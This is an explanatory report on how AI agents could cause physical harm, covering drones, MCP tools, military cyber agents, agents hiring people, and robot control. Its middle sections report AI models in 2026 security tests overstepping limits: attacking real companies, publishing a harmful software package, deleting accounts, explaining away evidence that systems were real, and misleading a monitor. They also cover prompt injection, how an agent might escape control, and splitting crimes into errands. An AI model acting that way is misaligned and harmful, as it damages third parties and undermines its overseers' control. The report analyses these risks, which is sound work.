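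Drones are a useful test of whether cheap weapons could let anyone threaten humanity as a whole. Stanley told Congress that millions of drones are produced each year under the model demonstrated in Ukraine, many costing less than $1,000. At $1,000 each, one drone for each of the world's 8 billion people would cost $8 trillion, roughly three times what all governments spend on their armed forces in a year. Factories making four million a year would need 2,000 years to build that many. A small group could commit a terrible attack with far fewer, but it could not come close to threatening everyone, and a large purchase would attract attention.

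A state could do much more harm than a small group, especially if its factories needed few workers, and it could attack the food, power and hospitals that people depend on instead of attacking people one by one. But each drone attack requires building and launching a drone, while a contagious disease spreads without further production. Limits on materials and money are therefore less reassuring for biological weapons, and detection matters more.

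### Does defence gain as much as attack?

AI also helps people find attackers, repair software and design countermeasures. Its effect on the world's safety depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more, and how soon.

Drones currently give attackers a cost advantage. Stanley described firing a multi-million-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone as "a losing equation". If each missile costs $2 million, a defender spends $2 billion to stop 1,000 drones, 100 times the $20 million they cost the attacker. A single missile may still be good value if it saves a $50 million radar, but a country that has to fire such missiles every week will run short of them.

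Lasers and high-power microwaves could reverse the cost ratio. Emil Michael (2026), the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Congress that they offer a low cost per shot against drones and some other weapons. At a hypothetical $100 a shot, stopping the same 1,000 drones would cost $100,000, and the attacker would spend 200 times as much as the defender. This leaves out the price of the laser, and fog can stop a laser from hitting its target. Michael also said the department has pursued such weapons for decades and is only now close to fielding them at scale. His office funds the work, so its forecasts deserve some caution.

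Defenders have an advantage in software that they lack against drones. Once a company repairs a flaw, every customer who installs the repair is safe from it, whereas shooting down one drone does not stop the next. The danger is greatest after someone finds the flaw and before customers install the repair. AI can help both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but a hospital with old equipment may still take months to update it.

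Defences also tend to protect whatever their owners consider most important. The US office that develops protection against small drones has asked for more than $580 million in research and testing funds for fiscal year 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon's Counter-Drone Task Force Seeks More Than $580 Million For R&D*. Anything the office develops will have to be bought and installed site by site, and a laser that guards an air base will not protect a stadium in the next town.

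## What can AI agents do through digital connections?

An AI agent with an email account or a payment card can act immediately, whereas a weapon design can't do any harm until somebody builds the weapon. What the agent can do depends on the accounts, permissions and tools that people give it, and on any others it finds itself.

An AI agent connected to an employee's calendar can find a free afternoon if it has permission to read, and can also cancel every meeting that week if it has permission to edit. With access to the employee's email account, it can write to clients in the employee's name, and with a payment card it can hire a venue. The calendar service checks that each request carries a valid credential, such as a password or digital key, but has no way to check whether the employee wanted a meeting cancelled.

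A company can have the agent's software refuse calls or wait for approval, and it can also limit the account the agent uses. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey in which 68% of those who had deployed agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

Tools that only read information are mostly harmless by themselves, but they can be risky when an agent also has tools that act. If an agent reads a file that contains a password and can also log in, it can do whatever the password allows. An agent may also read a web page where somebody has planted instructions for it, a trick called prompt injection. These instructions have little effect unless the agent has a tool for carrying them out, such as one that sends money.

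General-purpose tools are harder to control than narrow ones. A function that sends cryptocurrency does one thing, and a company can decide whether to allow it. A web browser logged in as an employee lets the agent do nearly everything the employee can do online.

### How MCP makes connections easy

Without a common standard, a developer has to write a separate connector for each pairing of agent program and service. Five agent programs and 100 services could need 500 connectors. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, in November 2024 to remove most of this work. Each service has a small program, called an MCP server, that lists that service's tools in a standard format. Any agent program that follows the standard can show the list to its model and pass the model's calls to the server. The same five programs and 100 services then need only 105 pieces of software,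 one for each program and each service.

Developers can write servers for services they don't own. Stein found a Google Calendar server that an outside developer had published in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its app and eight months before OpenAI did.

MCP can help a service confirm whose account an agent is using, but not whether the owner would approve of a particular action. Zhu and Cai conclude that the standard lets tools work together but doesn't make it safe to give an agent the authority to use them.

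### What 177,000 tools can do

Developers publish many MCP servers openly, so researchers can count them. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the directory Smithery for servers published between November 2024 and February 2026, and found 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and servers that no GitHub user had marked as a favourite, then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check that the rest were real servers with clearly described tools. That left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

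The same model sorted the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 items without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on the kind of tool 81% of the time.

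| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

About a third of the published tools let an agent take actions, but developers download these far more than the rest. Action tools rose from 27% of monthly downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Stein attributes the change mainly to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

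Downloads are a rough guide to use. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and they count installations. A developer may never use an installed server, or an agent may call one of its tools thousands of times. The figures also leave out ready-made connectors inside chat apps. The study counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a file server has three tools that read and seven that edit, each installation adds three to the perception count and seven to the action count, even if the user only wants to read files. The rise to 65% is therefore better evidence of what developers equip agents to do than of what agents do.

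The number of tools grew 36-fold between January 2025 and February 2026. Software and computing work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Agents are also helping to write the servers, and the share of new ones with signs of AI help rose from 6% to 62% over the same period.

To estimate the stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations and used a US Department of Labor survey of workers about how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Most action tools matched medium-stakes occupations, such as running computer systems. Finance had many more action tools than expected for such a high-stakes field. Other high-stakes servers handled medication, tax filing, legal documents and drone navigation, though their tools usually did the less risky part of the job. For example, medical tools processed images but did not authorise prescriptions.

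The number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 to 1,578, and by February 2026 they were about 8% of the total. This 34-fold increase is close to the growth in MCP tools generally. Stein also found a trend towards tools for paying in cryptocurrency, which gives users fewer ways to reverse a mistake. These figures cover only public servers, and companies may have built riskier tools for their own use.

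### How software reaches physical things

Agents can get people to do physical work by messaging and paying them, which the next section covers, but software also controls machines directly. In a power station, waterworks or factory, small industrial computers read sensors and then open valves, start motors or trip circuit breakers. Operators supervise these computers over a network and can change their settings. Companies often link that network to their office computers so that staff can collect data or engineers can log in from home. Heating, lifts and door locks in many buildings work in a similar way, and carmakers send software updates to vehicles wirelessly. Any person or program that obtains an operator's access can give the same commands as the operator.

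In December 2015, hackers who had broken into the networks of Ukrainian electricity distributors switched off substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Workers went to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. Software can also stop physical work without controlling the machinery. When the NotPetya worm destroyed data on the shipping company Maersk's computers in 2017, port terminals stalled because staff could no longer look up which container was which.

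Some developers now want to connect agents to equipment more directly. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard, which Zhu and Cai describe as a common software layer that agents could use to find and operate programmable devices from different makers.

### Could a military cyber agent bring down infrastructure?

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that states will build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without people, and that one could escape control and cause a catastrophe. They note that AI tools already help with nearly every stage of a cyberattack, so the main task left is to combine them.

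States also have reasons to use AI agents this way. Threatening an enemy's electricity, water and fuel is a powerful way to coerce it. A small country without nuclear weapons might want a system that would strike back automatically if an enemy destroyed its government. Dubber and Lazar expect competition to push states into using such agents before fully testing them. A robot tank that escapes control eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software can copy itself to other computers, and defenders would have to find every copy.

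Dubber and Lazar know of no public evidence that anyone has deployed such an agent. They say the weakest stage is the last, in which the agent must decide what to do inside a network and do it reliably, and that splitting a large model across distant computers makes it slow. They regard these as engineering problems that well-funded states could solve within a few years.

The size of the models may be a bigger obstacle to an AI agent's escape than past data thefts suggest. Thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of well-known companies unnoticed, but an escaped agent also has to run somewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Copying it over a 100-megabit connection takes about 22 hours, which a careless network owner could miss. Running it at a useful speed takes a dozen or more data-centre chips,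 and their owner is more likely to notice that they are busy. Smaller models need less equipment but are less capable, though this limit offers less protection as they improve.

Dubber and Lazar cite two 2017 worms, NotPetya and WannaCry, to show that even simple code can do great harm. Each was only a few hundred kilobytes, and together they caused more than $14 billion in damage. Neither caused a lasting collapse, however, because companies repaired and rebuilt their systems.

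The argument is least developed in the step from breaking into a network to causing a catastrophe. Dubber and Lazar's detailed scenario ends with an agent deleting voter records at an electoral commission, and they do not work through an attack on a power grid in the same way. To keep a country's power off, an agent would have to disrupt many sites with different equipment faster than crews could restore them. That is much harder than getting into one network, though a well-prepared attack might damage equipment that takes months to replace.

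### When test agents reached real companies

In the summer of 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a made-up company's system and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Developers use them to find out how dangerous a new model might be in a hacker's hands. They switch off the usual safeguards to measure the model's full ability, Semafor reported. An outside testing firm, Irregular, built the exercises for all of the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google described below, and its test environments had internet access by mistake.

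After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the three it found. Anthropic then found a fourth that the search had missed. Another search, of about 481 million records, found no others as serious. Anthropic published a fuller account in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In all four incidents, Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access but had not listed which systems they were allowed to attack.

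During the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found credentials that gave it a route to the real internet. To reach its target, it decided to publish a harmful software package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. It spent most of the run trying to open an account there, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside computers had already installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security firms that check new packages. One firm leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database.

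In a test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a made-up company's chat application. After failing for most of the run, it found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. The same company was attacked in three other runs of the test. Opus 4.7 also found accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI models had left.

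An exercise shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model then checked whether the internet it could reach was real, decided that it was a sealed copy, and searched nearby addresses for the flag. It broke into one company's system but stopped when it recognised the name of a real business.

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work because of a fault in Anthropic's set-up. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. It went on to enter a machine belonging to an unrelated organisation, change the machine's settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its computing allowance.

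Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reports that Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a security weakness in another company's systems. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* cites a press report that the model also altered those systems. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for the model's internet access and promised a full account later.

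Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the later disclosures, including Meta's, to one exercise. Its instructions gave the model the name of a made-up company and the target's addresses inside the test network. Irregular's engineers had not noticed that a real website used the same name. Some models looked for the company outside the test network and found the real website.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, though Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after a newspaper report. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, describes the exercise, in which Gemini had to retrieve information from software belonging to a made-up company that shared its name with a real one. In one run it guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two it used login details it found in public. Google said that Gemini stopped once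 it worked out that the companies were real, but by these press accounts it had already entered their systems. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's view that there was no damage and no misalignment, meaning that the model had not acted against its developers' intentions. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google also said it had not needed to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended.

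### Configuration error or poor judgement?

In Anthropic's four incidents, people had left the internet connection open, and Anthropic says the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. The OpenAI models in the July case instead used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of their test. In another test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access but, according to OpenAI (2026), did not tell them which uses were allowed. The institute identified 19 events, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

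The open connection doesn't explain why some models carried on and others stopped. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models. The harness is the software around a model. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and acted recklessly, pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

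The evidence comes largely from replays, in which Anthropic restarted each model partway through its run with altered information. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of those results to be signs of a real system. During the actual run, the model had clearly described only about 1% that way. When it had clearer evidence as it chose to publish the package, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Telling it outright that it was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package, though in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do so.

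Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote that its target was real but assumed that somebody had arranged for the company to take part. When the company's system carried a notice forbidding access, the model touched that system in 23% of replays, down from 69%, and most of the remaining activity was reading. A direct instruction from the operator stopped it every time. The model would probably have behaved better if the original prompt had stated the limits.

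The research model stopped partly by luck, since it did so in only 5.5% of replays from the same point. But when Anthropic gave it a working way to abandon the task, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 also tried to quit, so a reliable way to quit might have prevented the harm from both models even with the internet connection open.

Anthropic also blames its own decision to leave some exercises out of Mythos 5's training. These exercises reward a model for giving up when a legitimate obstacle makes a task impossible. Anthropic had weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and its employees preferred the version without them. It now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. A version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

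Such runs were rare. Irregular reports them in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and Anthropic's first search found six in 141,006 runs. But these rates include many runs in which the model had no reason to look elsewhere. When Anthropic simulated an impossible task with a way out, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. The rates in real use are probably lower, because the test tries to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly believed they were in a simulation.

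### What the incidents show about intent

Every model had instructions to break into something, and Anthropic found that its models kept to that task. They did not work with other agents or try to hide what they had done, and none copied itself to another machine, as a model trying to escape might do. The incidents are therefore good evidence that a model can harm strangers while carrying out what it interprets as its task. They give little reason to think that current models seek power or freedom.

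It is harder to tell what the models believed. Anthropic admits that in July it relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. In later tests, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that its operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools that turn a model's internal activity into words also found signs in Mythos 5's activity that the internet was real at 44 of the 234 points where it referred to a simulation. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tools' output can be false. The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

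In these incidents, Anthropic's models worked for 10 to 34 hours without human direction and chose new targets when their first ones failed, which is some progress on the stage that Dubber and Lazar call weakest. But the models mostly used basic techniques, and Irregular says that the website with the matching name lacked several common protections. None of the companies reported that a model had reached a power grid or a factory.

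Anthropic has published far more about its incidents than Meta or Google, and has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate them. Irregular's account is less complete. The company attributes the problem to a single exercise, but Anthropic describes a different exercise for each of its first three incidents, and a clash of company names doesn't explain the harmful package. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, also reported criticism that Irregular had given no dates or other details that outsiders could use to check its claims.

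## Can an AI agent act through people?

An AI agent that can send messages and spend money can get a person to do what it can't do itself, such as collecting a parcel or walking into a building. It can hire the person, persuade them, or instruct them, for example by emailing an employee from the manager's account. An agent may be able to get a physical task done for a small fee even if today's robots can't do it.

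Persuasion can work without payment. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a criminal law paper, recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who in December 2021 told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied that this was wise and that he could do it. Police arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence, and the sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he had acted. Chail was mentally ill and the plan was his own, so the chatbot strengthened an intention he already had. Hiring is easier to study because one hiring marketplace lists its jobs publicly.

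### How RentAHuman works

Software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani opened RentAHuman in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). People list their skills, location and price, and AI agents can hire them.

A developer connects an agent to the site through MCP or an ordinary programming interface. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, the agent can then search for people by location and hourly rate. It messages someone suitable or posts a task, which the site calls a bounty, and waits for applicants. The payer puts the money into escrow. API Evangelist, which catalogues programming interfaces, lists payment by card or in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency tied to an ordinary currency. The worker does the job and sends proof, often a photo or video, and the payer approves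 it and releases the money.

If the agent is paying, software can handle every step except the errand itself. The software also has to judge the proof that the errand was done, which is a weak point because a worker could send an old photo. The site offers spending controls for an agent's wallet, but an owner who sets none may learn about the errand only after paying for it.

### Many sign-ups, little work

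People signed up much faster than jobs appeared. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reported early on that RentAHuman listed about 164,000 people for hire and 81 agents posting jobs, or some 2,000 people for each agent. On the *RentAHuman* page of Y Combinator, which invested in the company, Liteplo claims 500,000 users within two weeks. By early December the site listed more than 787,000 profiles, so most of the growth came in the first fortnight. These are all the company's own counts. Artificial Studio (2026), an AI company's blog, relays an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit that found 400,000 fake profiles and no completed jobs. This account is second-hand, and Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* did confirm one payment, to the head of an AI start-up who had checked some software files.

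The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, offered his services to AI agents for two days and earned nothing. No agent contacted him, even at $5 an hour, so he applied for jobs himself. He got no reply about a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up, and when he hesitated it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. For a third job, putting up flyers at 50 cents each, he took a taxi to the pick-up point, learned on the way that it had moved, and arrived to find that the flyers weren't ready. All three jobs were advertising for AI start-ups.

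Other early jobs went no better. Gadget Review reports that 30 people applied to collect a parcel in San Francisco for $40, but nobody had collected it two days later. In March a bot called Klawfman hired a diver and content creator to release a lobster into the sea and film it. The bot announced that it had released the $270 fee, but the diver complained that nobody had paid him for two days' work. Futurism found that people were steering the bot, and that those people blamed the site for any problem with the payment.

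The company says it has since run larger projects, including data collection for robotics firms and a laundromat managed by an AI. It has published no results from these. By December its front page was advertising sign campaigns and user testing to anyone with a budget, and letting an AI agent choose the worker was one of several options.

### What 303 posted tasks show

The best evidence on what agents ask people to do comes from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, by two independent researchers, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026). On 20 February 2026 they downloaded all 303 tasks then visible on RentAHuman. People and agents had posted these tasks over the previous two weeks.

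Each of the 303 tasks carried a code showing how it was posted. People posted 204 through the website. The other 99, about a third, came through connections built for software, 47 by MCP and 52 by the programming interface. Only 28 accounts posted those 99. Workers could not see the difference, because the site labelled the poster as "human" on 300 of the tasks, including all 99.

The two researchers separately marked each task as relevant to security or not, discussed their disagreements, and left a task unmarked if they could not agree. They then sorted the marked tasks into six classes of abuse.

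| Class | Tasks | Example | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | Creating email accounts in bulk | $13 |
| Impersonation | 4 | Attending job interviews as someone else | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and checking | 12 | Phoning a library to confirm its opening hours | $10 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Following a page, with places for 500 people | $1 |
| Getting past login checks | 1 | Help with one-time passcodes | $60 |
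| Referral fraud | 5 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a paid link | $4 |

The classes add up to 35 tasks, or 12% of the total. Elsewhere Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 abusive tasks, or 17%, and they don't explain the difference. Their measure of agreement is also off. It is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of tasks on which the two coders agreed, and c is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. The reported κ is 0.86, but with the reported 24 disagreements in 303 tasks, κ cannot exceed about 0.84. If each coder marked one task in six, they would agree by chance on 72% of tasks, and κ would be near 0.7. That is still reasonable agreement, though it leaves more doubt about borderline cases.

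Some of the marked tasks look harmless. One agent offered to pay someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold drink. Mehta and Deshkumar list the task as reconnaissance or delivery and describe the man as a target. Krook quotes more of the post, in which the agent introduces the man as "my human David", so he was probably the agent's user. Other tasks are plainly abusive, such as a request for someone to pose as another person in interviews and daily work meetings with "discretion and confidentiality at all times".

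Abuse of this kind doesn't depend on AI. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, where people hire people, involved similar work. They counted a smaller share on RentAHuman.

The researchers could not establish whether an AI or a person was behind any of the 99 posts. Their evidence of automation is good. One account posted 20 tasks with a typical gap of 28 seconds between them, many posts reused a template, and one set asked for results at an address that only a program on the poster's own computer could read. But a person who writes a short script would leave the same traces. The researchers say software posted at least a third of the tasks, since a bot can also use the website, but the share posted by AI agents that chose the task themselves could be smaller.

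The study also can't show how much abuse took place. Workers had filled 295 of the 12,049 places on offer (2.4%), although another table gives 0.8%. Nearly two thirds of the filled places belonged to nine tasks, mostly social media campaigns. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a task required and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Of 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no places filled. Mehta and Deshkumar take this as a sign that posters often accept work without paying, but posters might equally have closed tasks that nobody had done.

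### Splitting a crime into errands

Krook worries that an agent could act like the mastermind in a heist film, the only character who knows the whole plan. The agent might hire one person to rent a van, another to drive it somewhere and a third to teach its user to pick locks. Each job is legal, and none of the three people would need to know that they were helping with a bank robbery.

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, applies the idea to stalking. An agent could have several strangers each report one ordinary fact about where a person goes, and only the agent and its user would see the pattern. A human stalker could do this too, but an agent can write and manage hundreds of errands in the time a person takes to arrange one.

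According to Krook, it may then be hard to hold anyone responsible. The law treats an AI agent as software, so nobody can prosecute it. The worker didn't know about the crime, the developer didn't foresee it, and the user may not have intended it. Krook assesses the liability of four parties (user, agent, developer and worker) in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. Only the user who orders a crime is clearly liable. In ten other outcomes, liability depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and in the remaining nine the party isn't liable.

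This count overstates the gap. Five of the 20 outcomes concern the agent itself, which can never be liable. A crime also doesn't need four guilty parties. If the user ordered the robbery, the courts can convict the user even if the van driver was innocent.

English law has dealt with unwitting helpers for centuries. In the sixteenth-century case of Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted him of murder but not her, because she had not known about the poison. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent, and treat the person who set the events in motion as the one who committed the crime. The same should apply when that person acts through an AI that directs the helper.

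Under this rule, workers can be guilty of helping with a crime only if they know at least the essential facts that make it one. Krook notes that someone who suspects the truth and avoids asking may count as knowing. Someone who phoned a library could claim innocence, but the person paid to impersonate someone in job interviews could hardly do so.

An innocent worker can still come under suspicion. Criminals already use fake job advertisements to get applicants to open bank accounts, and Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg's *Gefälschte Stellenanzeigen*, a consumer advice page, warns that the trail then leads to the applicants rather than the criminals. Krook expects the same when a user hides behind an anonymous account, since the hired worker may be the only person the police can identify. The problem is finding the guilty person, as the law already covers what to do once the police find them.

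Criminal law has a gap when nobody in the chain means any harm. In Krook's example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent hires people to set up what turns out to be a pyramid scheme. The innocent-agent rule requires a guilty person, and here nobody intended a crime. The gap may narrow as the scheme goes on, because a user who discovers it and lets it run can no longer plead ignorance, and the workers may come to understand it. Victims can also sue for negligence, which depends on what a reasonable person should have foreseen. JURIST's lawyer objects that an agent can write an unlawful instruction that its owner never saw and could not have predicted. That defence has been weaker since the test incidents of summer 2026 became public.

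Krook would close the gap with liability that doesn't depend on fault, by analogy with the British law on keepers of dangerous animals. This is reasonable for developers and users, who choose what an agent may do and can limit how much money it has. Krook would extend this liability to workers where the risks are common knowledge. That is harder to defend, because a worker who earns $10 for a photograph can't investigate who wants it or why.

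A worker who hasn't been paid also needs to know whom to sue. An agent can't be a party to a contract, so the worker's contract must be with the developer, the account's owner or the platform. JURIST's lawyer thinks RentAHuman's talk of agents that "hire" people leaves it unclear which one it is.

### How far could this go?

An agent would have no trouble finding applicants. Mehta and Deshkumar found a median of 29 applications per task. Among the abusive tasks, the passcode job drew 79 applications, and one that paid $150 for each verified financial account drew 35. Some applicants might have backed out on learning more, but refusals alone can't stop an agent that has dozens of others to choose from.

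Workers' failures are a bigger obstacle. If a plan needs 20 errands and each worker does the job properly nine times out of ten (an invented and probably generous figure), the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.9^20, or 12%. Hiring two people for every errand raises it to 82%, but doubles the wages and the number of people who know something about the plan.

Any of those people may report the agent. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is 90% with ten workers, 37% with 100 and under 1% with 500. Workers are less likely to report errands that look harmless. At 0.1% per worker, a 500-person operation would go unreported about 60% of the time. Splitting up a crime therefore helps to hide it, and a single report is useful only if someone can connect it to the other errands, though the agent still has to stop workers from comparing notes.

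Wages leave records as well. Paying 10,000 people $25 a day costs about $91 million a year. Card payments pass through companies that know who holds the account, while stablecoin payments are recorded on a public ledger, though the owner of a wallet may be unknown. Identity checks can also delay an agent, as PyPI's sign-up process delayed Claude Mythos 5. RentAHuman told JURIST's lawyer at registration that its tasks were not available in Iran, so it screens at least some workers. Workers have less protection against the agents, since they can't tell from the site's labels whether a person hired them.

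More skilled help is becoming available. Humwork, a start-up listed by Y Combinator, offers to connect a stuck agent to a human expert in under 30 seconds. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace and an older source of cheap human labour, closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*. Ordinary businesses remain the largest pool of people an agent could hire, and a machine shop that receives a plausible drawing and a valid payment may not ask who sent them.

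Writers on AI risk imagine much larger operations. Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could recruit human allies, and Ajeya Cotra describes people following instructions given through an earpiece. Those workers would have to cooperate for months or years, and would learn far more about their employer than someone who delivers a cold drink.

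## How well can AI models operate robots?

An AI agent that can't rely on hired people might use a robot instead. General AI models, the kind that also write text and code, can now assemble parts, stack blocks and fold towels with real robot arms, though they often take ten minutes to an hour on jobs that a person finishes in a minute or two. They are much worse at plugging in a cable, grabbing something that moves or controlling a robot hand with fingers. They have improved very quickly since July 2026.

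### Three ways to control a robot

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. A general model can **write a program** that finds the cup in the camera image, calculates where the gripper should go and sends the commands. The program then runs without the model. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of such programs, points out that people and agents can store a program, inspect it, repair it and reuse it for later tasks. But a program can handle only the situations its author thought of. If the cup slips in a way the program doesn't check for, the arm continues to the shelf with an empty gripper.

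In **direct control**, the model chooses each movement itself. It looks at the cup, picks a position for the gripper, looks at the result and picks the next position. It can react to an unexpected slip, but the arm has to wait for the model before every movement.

A **specialised robot model** is a neural network trained on movement data, mainly recordings of people steering robots through tasks. The most common kind, a vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a short instruction directly into arm movements, many times a second. It is fast and smooth, but like the surrogate models described earlier, it often fails in situations unlike those in its training data.

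Speed matters most for robots with legs. Berman, Ilie and colleagues estimate in *Claude plays robotics* (2026) that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second. The general models they tested at Anthropic produced one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers paused the simulation while the models worked, but even then no model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. An agent that uses a walking robot therefore usually leaves the balancing to a specialised controller and sends it commands such as "forward" or "turn left".

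A general model can also supervise a specialised one, accepting or changing each movement the specialised model proposes. On familiar kitchen tasks, every model that Berman and colleagues tried as a supervisor did worse than the specialised model working alone, because the supervisors changed good proposals. But on three new tasks that the specialised model could never finish, the best supervisors completed some.

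### One step of direct control

In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested direct control on a pair of real robot arms at a table. Their software sends the model the instruction, the current position of each arm, and pictures from three cameras, one above the table and one on each wrist. The model replies with a tool call that contains seven numbers for each arm: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation, and one for its opening, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open).

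The arm's motors need joint angles, so the software has to convert the target. A flat arm with two parts shows how. If the upper part has length a, the forearm has length b, and the target is a distance r from the shoulder, the elbow must bend away from straight by an angle θ, where

cos θ = (r² − a² − b²) / (2ab)

If an arm has two 30 cm parts and the target is 40 cm away, the elbow bends by about 96 degrees. For a target 61 cm away, the formula gives a cosine above 1, which no angle has, so the arm can't reach it. A real arm with six joints needs more equations, but engineers solved that problem long ago, and converting a target position into joint angles involves no AI.

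For safety, the software then trims any angle that exceeds the arm's limits and shortens any move that is too long, because a sudden sweep could break something or hurt someone nearby. Neither adjustment accounts for obstacles. The arms move, the cameras take new pictures, and the software adds them to the conversation for the next step.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on a robot that can walk and pick things up. It reports that the typical wait for the model was 25 seconds per request, and that waiting took up about 90% of the running time. Both successful object-handling runs lasted over an hour. In one successful run, the arm stopped short of its target or ran out of time on all 26 of its movements, but the model detected the gaps and adjusted its commands.

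### Project Fetch

In August 2025, Anthropic asked eight of its researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes how the company randomly split them into two teams of four and let only one team use its Claude model. After some practice with the manufacturer's hand-held controller, each team had to connect a computer to the dog's camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), write software to steer the dog, and make it fetch the ball by itself.

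The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the dog. The other team believed a wrong claim it found online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. The team with Claude also made a mistake when it told its dog to walk at one metre a second for five seconds. The other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the dog.

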